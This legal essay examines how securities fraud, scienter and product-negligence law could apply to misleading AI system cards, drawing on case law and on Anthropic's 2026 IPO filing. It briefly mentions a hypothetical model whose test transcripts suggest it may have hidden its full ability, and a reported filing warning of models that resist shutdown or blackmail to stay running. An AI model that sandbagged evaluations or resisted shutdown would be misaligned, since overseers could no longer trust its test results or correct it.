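A fact's importance doesn't by itself create a duty to disclose it. In *In re Time Warner Inc. Securities Litigation* (1993), the Second Circuit said that a company need not disclose a fact "merely because a reasonable investor would very much like to know" it. A missing fact can also matter less than it seems to, given the total mix of information. According to JD Supra, the same court later considered investors' complaint that Vivint had left a quarter's financial results out of its IPO documents, and decided that a reasonable investor would not have seen the omission as significantly altering the total mix.

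*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while it was holding talks with another company. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of such talks depends on how likely the merger is and how large an event it would be for the company. A merger is about the biggest event that can happen to a small company, so talks may be material well before a deal is likely.

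In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a company that sold a cold remedy had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Court unanimously refused to require statistical significance, because doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence and a reasonable investor may too. But a bare report of harm is not always material, and a court must consider its source and content. Mendelsohn and Brush note that the company's duty to disclose arose from what it was saying about safety while the reports came in.

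### A calculation and its limits

Suppose a developer omits a fact from its card that raises the chance of a $1 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so the omitted fact adds

0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000.

The calculation shows why a reader can reasonably care about a tiny change in probability. A developer could not defend the omission just by pointing out that the harm remains very unlikely. But how much $1 million matters depends on the reader. An investor in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would hardly notice it, but an insurer about to cover that harm for a $500,000 premium would very much want to know about it.

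Courts have good reasons not to turn this calculation into a rule. Nobody can measure the 0.1 points reliably. One honest expert could put the increase at 0.01 points and another at 1 point, which would put the added harm at $100,000 or $10 million. The formula also gives the same answer for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the risk, as for a rise from 20% to 20.1%. And if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, almost any fact becomes material, because one chance in a million of a $1 trillion loss is also an expected loss of $1 million. Courts therefore weigh probability and size, and ask how a reasonable reader would have judged the fact alongside the other available information.

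### The four gaps in the worked case

Leaving a fact out of the invented card creates a half-truth if the card's claim of "no meaningful uplift" or of low risk is misleading without that fact. Otherwise, it is a pure omission. This classification doesn't depend on which facts the signatories knew.

Omitting the run that crossed the threshold is the clearest half-truth, because the card describes what testing found and this run was part of it. A claimant might go further and argue that the sentence is false because readers would take it to mean that no run had shown meaningful uplift. The company could reply that it was summarizing all five runs and that one of them was a fluke. After *Matrixx*, it could not dismiss the run merely because one result in five is statistically weak.

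Failing to disclose that the testers had weaker tools probably creates a half-truth too. A customer who reads a product's card will assume the results apply to that product, and nothing in this card would make the customer doubt it. The company's best answer is that informed readers expect tests on unfinished versions. A safety researcher might accept that, but an ordinary business customer probably wouldn't, especially if the difference in tools was large.

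The card's silence about the remarks expressing suspicion that the model made in 18% of transcripts is harder to classify. The card makes no claim about how the model behaved during the tests, so a court that read each sentence separately might treat the silence as a pure omission. It is probably better classified as a half-truth, because "no meaningful uplift" reassures readers only if the tests brought out the model's full ability, and the remarks give some reason to doubt that they did. The company could check whether the model scored as well in transcripts with such remarks as in those without them. If it did, the 18% figure might not be material.

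Leaving out the employee's objection is a pure omission, because the card doesn't cover staff opinion and few readers would assume that everybody at a large company agreed. If the card had also stated that the company's biology experts endorsed the conclusion, omitting the objection could have made that statement a half-truth. What the employee said may matter more than the fact that someone objected. If the objection was about the run that crossed the threshold, for example, the company's real problem is that it left out the run. The statement that the risk is "low" is also partly an opinion, and courts have separate rules for misleading opinions.

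An investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) could therefore base a claim on the crossed threshold and probably on the tools. Whether the 18% supports a claim would be disputed. The objection would not support one by itself, though a court might consider the gaps together. If the company is a large developer under SB 53, its duty to summarize results might cover the crossed threshold even if the card had never mentioned uplift.

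### Would a complete card inform anybody?

Developers might object that a system card that had to mention everything important would be too long to inform anyone. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran to 150 pages. The Supreme Court likewise warned in *TSC* that companies afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". This was one of its reasons for requiring that a material fact be one that *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder.

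But the rules on half-truths require a card to include only the facts that keep its own claims from misleading people, not everything important, and the developer chooses those claims. In the worked case, the company could have filled the two clearest gaps with one sentence: "One of five runs crossed our threshold, and the testers had weaker tools than customers will have."

A longer card does not necessarily protect the developer either. Facebook argued that newspapers had already reported what Cambridge Analytica had done. The Ninth Circuit replied that the truth must reach the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to counterbalance the misleading impression. By the same reasoning, a caveat on page 140 may not offset a reassuring summary on page 1. This could also matter for OpenAI's short safety page on Astra, which makes its claim about alignment without the full card's caveat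 beside it.

A more serious worry is that developers will respond by saying less. After *Macquarie*, a company that publishes nothing about biology faces less risk of liability under Rule 10b-5(b) than one that publishes an incomplete account. Pyun describes a similar reaction in 2020, when SEC staff urged companies to keep their pandemic disclosures up to date and some advisers recommended caution about making any detailed forecasts.

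*On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update* presents an economic model in which managers disclose a wider range of information when they are forbidden to tell half-truths, and investors are more sceptical of silence. This gives some reason for optimism about banning half-truths, but the benefit depends on readers noticing what is missing. The specialists who study system cards do notice, but a small firm choosing a chatbot probably won't, and it would gain more from a law that lists what every card must contain.

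## Intent, knowledge and recklessness in fraud and securities law

A misleading statement about an important fact is not fraud unless the speaker had scienter. Courts have argued for more than a century about how much a speaker must know to have it, and whether a speaker who avoided learning the truth is as liable as one who lied.

### Honest belief

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. A Plymouth tramway company had told investors in its prospectus that it had the right to run its trams by steam, when it still needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. The directors took this consent for granted, but the Board refused it for most of the line, and the company failed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares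 because of the prospectus, sued the directors for deceit. He lost because the directors, though careless, believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell added that he would not find honest belief in someone who had "shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring into them".

Under section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that the matter is not as he represents it. It is also fraudulent if he is less confident than his words imply, or knows that he lacks the basis they imply. A developer could therefore commit fraud even if it believed its own conclusion.

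This rule suits claims about testing, because anyone who reads a test result assumes that somebody did the work behind it. Suppose a developer writes that "extensive testing" showed a model to be safe, when one engineer spent an afternoon on it. The developer may believe the model is safe, and may be right, but it knows the testing was not extensive. A team that writes "we are confident" while privately giving itself a 40% chance of being wrong has a similar problem.

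The wording of real disclosures is usually harder to judge. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly claimed that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The claim matched the company's central estimate but arguably implied more confidence than the company showed in private.

State courts describe the state of mind required for fraud in different ways. In an opinion that appears in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*, a Nebraska court found that its own decisions had applied two different tests. Some allowed a claimant to win by showing that the speaker had recklessly asserted something as fact without knowing whether it was true, while others also required proof of an intent to deceive.

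### Recklessness

The leading securities case is *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The president of a small Chicago brokerage persuaded customers to invest in accounts that did not exist, and he hid the fraud by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the firm's auditors for failing to discover this rule. The Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, which it defined as "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud", so negligence is not enough. It left open whether recklessness also counts. The federal appeals courts have since accepted that it does, but they define it differently.

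The narrowest test of recklessness, conscious disregard, requires that the speaker knew of a serious risk that the statement would mislead and made it anyway. Someone who never noticed the risk is not reckless under this test, however obvious it was to others.

The Seventh Circuit's test in *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977) is wider. It requires "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" and a danger of misleading people that the speaker knew about or that was so obvious the speaker must have known. A claimant can therefore rely on how obvious the danger was, without finding a document in which the speaker admits to seeing it. The test still requires far more than negligence. In another case that year, the same court called recklessness a lesser form of intent rather than a greater degree of negligence.

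The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, requires "deliberate recklessness". In *Silicon Graphics* (1999) it held that recklessness counts only if it reflects some degree of intentional or conscious misconduct, which sounds close to conscious disregard. A year later, in *Howard v. Everex*, it applied the standard less narrowly and revived a claim against a chief executive who had signed financial statements that other people prepared. The court said that a speaker is reckless if he had reasonable grounds to believe that the statement misstated or omitted material facts but failed to obtain those facts, although he could have done so "without extraordinary effort". An executive who signs a system card therefore cannot safely assume that its contents are somebody else's responsibility.

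The Ninth Circuit has also applied its test to safety research. In *Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* (2016), a drug company had told investors that animal studies supported the safety of its weight-loss drug, but not that rats in one study had developed cancer or that the Food and Drug Administration had asked for regular updates on that study. Arena's scientists may have sincerely believed that the cancers arose in a way that would not occur in humans. The court still let the case proceed, because Arena had cited the animal studies as a reason for confidence while it knew the regulator was worried about one of them. A developer that dismisses a bad test run as a fluke could be in a similar position, though it may have no regulator asking about the run.

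### Wilful blindness

The law may treat a person who avoids learning a fact as though he knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha had copied a French competitor's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying, and he found no problem. The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind to the competitor's patent. Under the Court's test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

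Willful blindness is harder to prove than recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial risk. In *Global-Tech*, a patent case, the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, where judges had long applied it to people who deliberately avoided learning what they were carrying or selling.

Pentalpha's treatment of its lawyer is a warning for developers that hire outside evaluators. A favourable report protects a developer much less if staff withheld prompts they expected to expose problems. Withholding them might even be the deliberate step that proves wilful blindness.

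### Unclear rules and unclear words

Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and "catastrophic risk" have no settled meaning. A developer's lawyers can often find a reading that makes a model card accurate, and it may matter whether anyone at the company understood the words that way when it published the card.

*Safeco v. Burr* (2007) appears to help the developer. The insurer Safeco had to tell consumers when their credit reports led it to charge them more, but it believed this duty did not cover first-time applicants. The Supreme Court held that Safeco had violated the law but not recklessly, because the statute was unclear, neither the appeals courts nor the regulator had given guidance, and Safeco's reading was reasonable. In a footnote, the Court suggested that a company with a reasonable reading was safe whatever it had privately intended.

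Two pharmacy chains later relied on *Safeco* in a case about the False Claims Act, the federal law against cheating the government. The chains had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes. According to the whistleblowers who sued, they reported their full retail prices even though they sold many drugs to other customers at a discount, and they knew this was wrong. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous and an honest company could have read it as they did. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence. It held that the Act's knowledge requirement depends on what the defendant believed when it made the claim, not on what a reasonable person might have believed or what its lawyers think of afterwards.

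In *SuperValu*, the Court distinguished *Safeco* as a case about a different statute, so *Safeco* still protects some companies under laws that penalize "willful" violations. But *SuperValu* is the better guide to a fraudulent system card because the Court based it partly on the common law of fraud, including section 526 of the Restatement. *SuperValu* would apply directly to a developer that knowingly made false claims about safety to get paid under a federal contract.

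*SuperValu* also protects honest developers. If staff truly understood "no meaningful uplift" to refer to the average of all their runs, they did not lie just because most readers understood it differently. They would still need evidence that they understood it that way at the time, such as a definition in the test plan.

### Pleading and proof

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors' complaints must set out specific facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. The court normally halts the exchange of evidence until it has decided whether the complaint is sufficient, so investors have to find these facts without access to the company's files.

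The Supreme Court explained this requirement in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007). A judge must consider all the alleged facts together and compare the inference of fraud with the innocent explanations. The inference must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference". An inference of fraud that is only as strong as the innocent explanation is therefore enough at this stage, but at trial the investors must show that fraud is more likely than not.

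Judges don't put numbers on these inferences, but an example shows how the pleading and trial standards differ. Suppose that, on the facts alleged, there is a 40% chance that executives lied, a 35% chance that they were in a hurry and a 25% chance that they misread a chart. Fraud is the most likely single explanation, so the complaint may survive a motion to dismiss. If the evidence at trial leaves those chances unchanged, the investors will lose, because there is a 60% chance that the executives did not lie.

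The strongest evidence of scienter is usually proof that the defendants had seen contrary information. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), investors alleged that executives of the clothing retailer AnnTaylor called its stock levels healthy while knowing that its warehouses were full of old clothes it could hardly sell. The Second Circuit said that investors can plead scienter by showing that defendants knew facts or had access to information that contradicted their statements, or that they failed to check information they had a duty to monitor. But investors who rely on access must identify the reports that contained the information, which is difficult for outsiders.

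Some investors try to reconstruct internal reports from other evidence. Investors suing the chipmaker Nvidia combined accounts from former employees with an outside firm's estimate of how many chips the company had sold to cryptocurrency miners. They argued that the chief executive must have seen similar figures in internal sales data. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed in 2023, over a dissent. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in December 2024 without ruling, so how far an expert's estimate can replace the documents is still unsettled.

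At trial, jurors can infer intent from how a document was made. In the criminal trial of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, the jury saw a favourable report on the company's technology that bore the logo of the drug company Pfizer. Theranos had written the report, and Holmes admitted adding the logo. In January 2022, the jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

A system card's editing history may be the most revealing evidence. If somebody deleted a sentence about a bad result after a colleague had called it alarming, the company will struggle to argue that it overlooked the result. Access logs might prove that an executive never opened a file, which helps to rebut actual knowledge but supports a claim that he lacked the basis for the disclosure that his signature implied he had.

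### Securities claims that do not require scienter

Some securities laws require much less than Rule 10b-5 does.

| Provision | Who can sue | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5: fraud in buying or selling securities | Investors and the SEC | Scienter |
| Section 17(a)(1): schemes to defraud buyers | The SEC | Scienter |
| Section 17(a)(2): obtaining money or property through a misleading statement | The SEC | Negligence |
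| Section 17(a)(3): practices that operate as a fraud on buyers | The SEC | Negligence |
| Section 11: misleading registration statement, claim against the company | Investors | None |
| Section 11: the same, claim against directors, underwriters and certain others | Investors | None, but defendants escape if they prove due diligence |
| Section 12(a)(2): misleading prospectus or related oral statement | Investors, against the seller | None, but sellers escape if they prove that they did not know and could not have known with reasonable care |

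The differences within section 17(a) come from its wording. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court reasoned that a "scheme" to "defraud" implies intent, but that a person can obtain money through an untrue statement without intending to deceive. It also reasoned that whether a practice "operates" as a fraud depends on its effect on buyers. Lower courts have since required the SEC to prove negligence under the provisions on untrue statements and fraudulent practices.

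Under section 11, the company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. If an expert such as an auditor vouched for part of the document, they need only show that they had no reasonable grounds to disbelieve that part. A laboratory that tests AI models would count as an expert only if its profession gave authority to its statements and it had agreed to be named in the filing.

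*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) shows how demanding this defence is. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, overstated its finances when it sold bonds to the public. One defendant had joined the board about a month before the offering and relied on colleagues' assurances that the company was sound. The court held him liable because he had not investigated anything himself. He would have had a good defence to a fraud claim, since he believed those assurances.

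### Anthropic's offering and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic is now subject to these rules. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It raised $81.3 billion in an offering priced at $83 a share and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has put off its own offering until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors who buy OpenAI's shares privately can sue under Rule 10b-5, but they have no registration statement to support a section 11 claim.

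Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They are unusually frank about the limits of testing. Anthropic told investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*) and that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed" (The New Republic, *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). It also warned of models that resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

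Such warnings make some claims harder to bring. A coalition of advocacy organizations alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), but an investor could hardly claim that Anthropic hid a danger it had warned about. A general warning would not excuse hiding a specific failure, as the Facebook case showed, but Anthropic also cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI autonomy producing unintended results (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

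A promise can also be fraudulent if the speaker never intended to keep it. On the day trading began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Yet Mowshowitz read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The statements may be compatible, since a company can delay an unsafe model without agreeing to a general slowdown. Even if they conflict, a claimant would have to prove what Amodei intended when he made the pledge.

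In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a section 11 claimant must have bought shares issued under the misleading registration statement. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. If those shares were not registered in the offering, an investor who bought on the stock exchange may be unable to prove that her shares were.

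Section 11 does not cover a system card outside the registration statement, but Rule 10b-5 might. The Second Circuit held in *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998) that detailed drug advertisements in medical journals could support a securities claim if market professionals relied on them to value the company. Analysts who follow Anthropic have at least as much reason to read its system cards as drug company analysts have to read those advertisements.

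### Exaggerated claims about AI

Regulators have so far concentrated on companies that claimed to have AI they lacked or whose AI did not work as they said. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in a machine-learning system that predicted which investments would do well, but it had not done so. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. The SEC did not have to prove scienter, because the main antifraud provision it used requires only negligence.

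In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, when most orders needed human help. The SEC relied on section 17(a)(2), so again it needed to show only negligence. It imposed no fine, partly because Presto had cooperated and was in financial trouble.

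Prosecutors have to prove much more. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases for users, when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere did the work by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. They also allege that he restricted access to the automation figures within the company. Proof of this would be strong evidence of intent, because people seldom hide figures that they think support their claims.

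Private suits have had mixed results. Investors in Zillow alleged that the property company attributed the growth of its home-buying business to better pricing methods, when staff were raising the algorithm's offers to win more houses. In December 2022 a federal court in Seattle let much of the case proceed. In September 2023 a court in Ohio dismissed claims over the lender Upstart's vaguer praise for its AI model but allowed claims over more specific statements about what the model could do. A year later, a judge in San Francisco dismissed a complaint about Tesla's self-driving technology, with permission to amend it. She found that some of the statements concerned future plans and that the investors had not adequately alleged that others were false when the company made them.

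These companies were all accused of making their technology sound better than it was. Fraud law does not require exaggeration, so a system card that understates what a model can do can also be fraudulent. People who bought the model for its abilities would not feel cheated, but an investor who relied on a low estimate of its danger can be misled just as badly as one who relied on an exaggeration. Specific claims about test results are also easier to sue over than general enthusiasm.

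### The signatories' state of mind

Suppose the company in the worked case is publicly listed and an investor sues the senior staff who signed the card. The table applies each test to the two facts those staff knew or could have learned from their own files.

| Test | The run in the unopened annex | The weaker tools |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Not met | Met if they also knew that leaving this out would mislead |
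| Lack of the implied confidence or basis | Met if they knew that their signatures implied they had read the results | Met if they knew that the tests could not support the claim |
| Conscious disregard | Met only if they suspected a bad result | Met if they saw a serious risk of misleading customers |
| Extreme departure from ordinary care | Arguable, especially if reviewing results was their job | Likely if the difference was large and its effect obvious |
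| Deliberate recklessness | Met if they had reason to expect a bad result and could easily have checked | Met if they consciously left readers with a false picture |
| Wilful blindness | Met only if they strongly suspected the result and avoided the file on purpose | Unnecessary, because they knew the fact |

The annex may be weaker evidence against the signatories than it appears. Busy executives routinely leave attachments unopened, and a 300-page file called "supporting data" would not alert them to anything. If the covering email mentioned a run above the threshold, not opening the file would probably be reckless under *Sundstrand* and *Everex*. A reply from the signatories asking the testers to send nothing more until after the launch would come close to proving wilful blindness.

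The weaker tools are the investor's strongest point because the signatories' knowledge of them is not in dispute. The signatories would argue that they thought the difference was too small to matter, or that readers would expect it. Under *SuperValu*, the court would ask whether they really thought so at the time. If a signatory deleted a mention of the tools from an early draft of the card, the reason for the deletion could decide the case.

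The signatories had never seen the 18% figure or the employee's objection, so neither shows that they lied. The investor could argue that the signatories should have asked the testers how the model had behaved, but that is ordinarily an allegation of negligence. The argument is stronger if the same suspicion had often appeared in earlier models' outputs and the signatories knew it. If a manager deliberately kept the objection from them, the manager's state of mind may matter more than theirs, depending on whose knowledge the court attributes to the company.

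The result changes if the company repeats "no meaningful uplift" in a registration statement, because section 11 would make it liable to investors for a materially misleading claim even if every signatory had been honest. To avoid liability, directors would have to prove that they had investigated reasonably, and after *BarChris* they could not rely on an annex that nobody on the board had asked about. The 18% figure would also weaken their defense, since a director who asked the testers whether anything had cast doubt on the results would probably have heard about it.

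## Negligence and the duty to find out in product safety law

A developer that honestly believed a false system card was accurate usually has a good defence to fraud, but not to negligence. In negligence, a court also considers constructive knowledge, which is what the company would have known if it had taken reasonable care. Lawyers usually plead this as "knew or should have known". Product safety law has developed the idea furthest, since manufacturers are usually better placed than their customers to discover a danger.

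### Known and knowable risks

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and the lack of those warnings left it not reasonably safe. A seller need not warn of a risk that nobody could have foreseen at the time of sale.

The leading case in California is the state Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, alleged that he had developed lung disease from working near asbestos insulation at a naval shipyard between 1941 and 1976. The manufacturers wanted to show that even leading scientists could not have known of the danger at the time. Anderson argued that the state of science was irrelevant because he was suing in strict liability, where fault doesn't matter. The court allowed the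 evidence, asking, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" It limited strict liability for failure to warn to risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge of the day.

This brings strict liability close to negligence, but the court kept a difference between them. A negligence claimant must show that a reasonable manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned about it, while a strict liability claimant need only show that the risk was knowable and the warning inadequate. A manufacturer whose own tests contradict those of other scientists might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape liability for negligence, but it would still be strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the difference was often "a distinction without a substantial difference", since a claimant must prove actual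 or constructive knowledge either way. The California Supreme Court later applied the same rule to prescription drugs.

If outside researchers publish a reliable way to get dangerous help from an AI model, its developer can't safely rely on its own reassuring tests. It is probably more common for the developer to know of a risk that outsiders don't, because it has transcripts that nobody else has seen. The rule covers known risks as well as knowable ones, so a developer would have only a weak argument that its private test results don't count because they are not the "generally recognized" knowledge to which the court referred in *Anderson*.

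A claimant who can't prove even constructive knowledge may still have a design defect claim. In a separate opinion in *Anderson*, Justice Broussard pointed out that a product can be defective because it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, regardless of what its manufacturer could have known.

### The duty to test

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), another asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They must keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products as thoroughly as the danger warrants. The Restatement (Third) charges a seller with knowledge of whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. A developer that skips an obvious test therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't know what the test would have shown.

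The claimant still has to show what the test would have revealed. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeals court refused to recognize an independent duty to conduct long-term tests when nobody knew what they would have found. This should be less of an obstacle with AI models, because an expert can run the missing test years later if the developer has kept the weights and the court orders access.

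A duty to warn can also arise after the sale. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) requires a warning if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, the seller can identify the users and reach them effectively, the users are likely to be unaware of the risk, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. A developer that sells access through accounts can quickly message every customer, but one that has released its weights for anyone to download may not know who has them.

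The Restatement describes constant monitoring after sale as too burdensome for most sellers, though courts have long required it of drug manufacturers. A developer that already scans conversations for abuse would have difficulty arguing that monitoring is impractical. But scanning conversations doesn't mean that the developer knows everything in them.

### Careless statements

Product claims normally concern injuries. A business that loses money by relying on a carelessly prepared system card would more naturally claim negligent misrepresentation. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second), a company that supplies false information to guide others in their business is liable for the financial losses they suffer by justifiably relying on it, if the company took too little care in obtaining or communicating the information.

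The section allows a claim only by someone who lost money by relying on the information in the kind of transaction the speaker had in mind. The claimant must also belong to a limited group that the speaker either meant to guide or knew would receive the information from its original recipient. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors lost money in a computer company after its auditor approved inaccurate accounts. The California Supreme Court adopted this limit so that an auditor who makes a careless mistake does not owe damages to everyone who reads the accounts.

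A customer that received a system card during negotiations would probably qualify, but a stranger who found it online probably wouldn't. If the speaker has a public duty to provide the information, however, section 552 extends liability beyond this limit to the people the duty is meant to protect. A claimant could argue that California's SB 53 creates such a duty, though a court may well decide that the legislature wanted to prevent catastrophes, not customers' business losses.

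A careless statement can lead to physical harm to someone other than the person who relied on it. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. A student at his next school alleged that he had molested her. The California Supreme Court let her sue over the references even though she had never read them, because the new school had allegedly relied on them. Someone injured by an AI model could make a similar argument if a business had deployed the model because of a reassuring model card.

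### A reporting duty, step by step

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The Act covers physical articles, so the duty probably doesn't apply to a chatbot on a website. But the Commission's regulations are unusually precise about when a company counts as knowing something.

The duty to report begins when a manufacturer, distributor or retailer obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Failure to comply with certain safety rules also triggers the duty. The company must report even if it isn't certain, and it can deny in its report that the product is defective. It must consider complaints, lawsuits, test data and any design changes it made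 for safety reasons.

The Commission treats the company as having the information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. The information should then reach the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting within five working days. If it is unclear whether the information is reportable, the company may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the Commission assumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have uncovered. The company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. Even if it could use all three periods consecutively, it would have only about 16 working days.

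The Act imposes civil penalties only on companies that "knowingly" fail to report, but under its definition a company is also presumed to know what a reasonable person in the circumstances would have known after taking due care. A company can therefore violate the Act "knowingly" through negligence. Since 2022, the maximum civil penalty has been $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Criminal penalties require a knowing and wilful violation.

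Other industries' rules start the clock at different points.

| | Consumer products | Vehicles | Prescription drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the report | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is hazardous | A defect that the manufacturer has determined to be related to safety | A serious side effect that the drug's labelling does not list |
| Deadline | 24 hours | Five working days | 15 calendar days |
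| Must the company have concluded that its product is at fault? | No | Yes, though a federal court has held that the duty also arises when it should have done so | No |

The vehicle rule gives companies a reason to put off reaching a conclusion, which is why the court's extension of it matters. The drug rule avoids this problem because a company must report a suspected side effect even if it doubts that the drug was responsible.

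According to federal prosecutors, two executives of the American distributor for Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, received reports in September 2012 that Gree's dehumidifiers could catch fire. The companies kept selling them for at least six months without telling the Commission, and recalled them in September 2013. Gree agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016 and to criminal penalties of $91 million in 2021. In November 2023, a jury convicted the two executives of failing to report, and a judge later sentenced each of them to more than three years in prison. Prosecutors had evidence that the executives actually knew of the danger, so they did not have to rely on constructive knowledge.

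### The European Union's new rules

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Companies can't claim under the Directive, and neither can someone whose only loss is the money they spent on a disappointing model.

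The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless or knew anything. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company can defend itself by proving that the defect was undiscoverable given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. What its own staff knew is irrelevant. The EU's Court of Justice held that the same defence in an older directive refers to the most advanced knowledge, so long as that knowledge was accessible. An adviser to the court gave the example of research by a scientist in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find.

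Two other rules could matter more to someone suing an AI developer. The first allows a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible to ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Under the second, the court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to comply.

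The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it will often have to explain how the model works and what its tests found.

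### Failure-to-warn suits against chatbot makers

American courts have so far decided only preliminary questions about chatbots. The most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was not a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as one for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, saw the ruling as a significant step for software generally.

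The judge also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed. Garcia had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge did not require her to show that she usually heeded warnings. The judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care, relying partly on allegations that they knew of the risks.

Garcia also sued Google, which had allegedly helped to build the technology. She accused it of aiding and abetting Character.AI's wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge. The judge found that her allegations about Google's internal research into the dangers of an earlier model were enough to plead that knowledge at that stage. Rulings like this might tempt developers to do less safety research, since the results can become evidence against them. Constructive knowledge reduces that temptation, because a developer that skips the research may still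 be liable in negligence for what it would have found.

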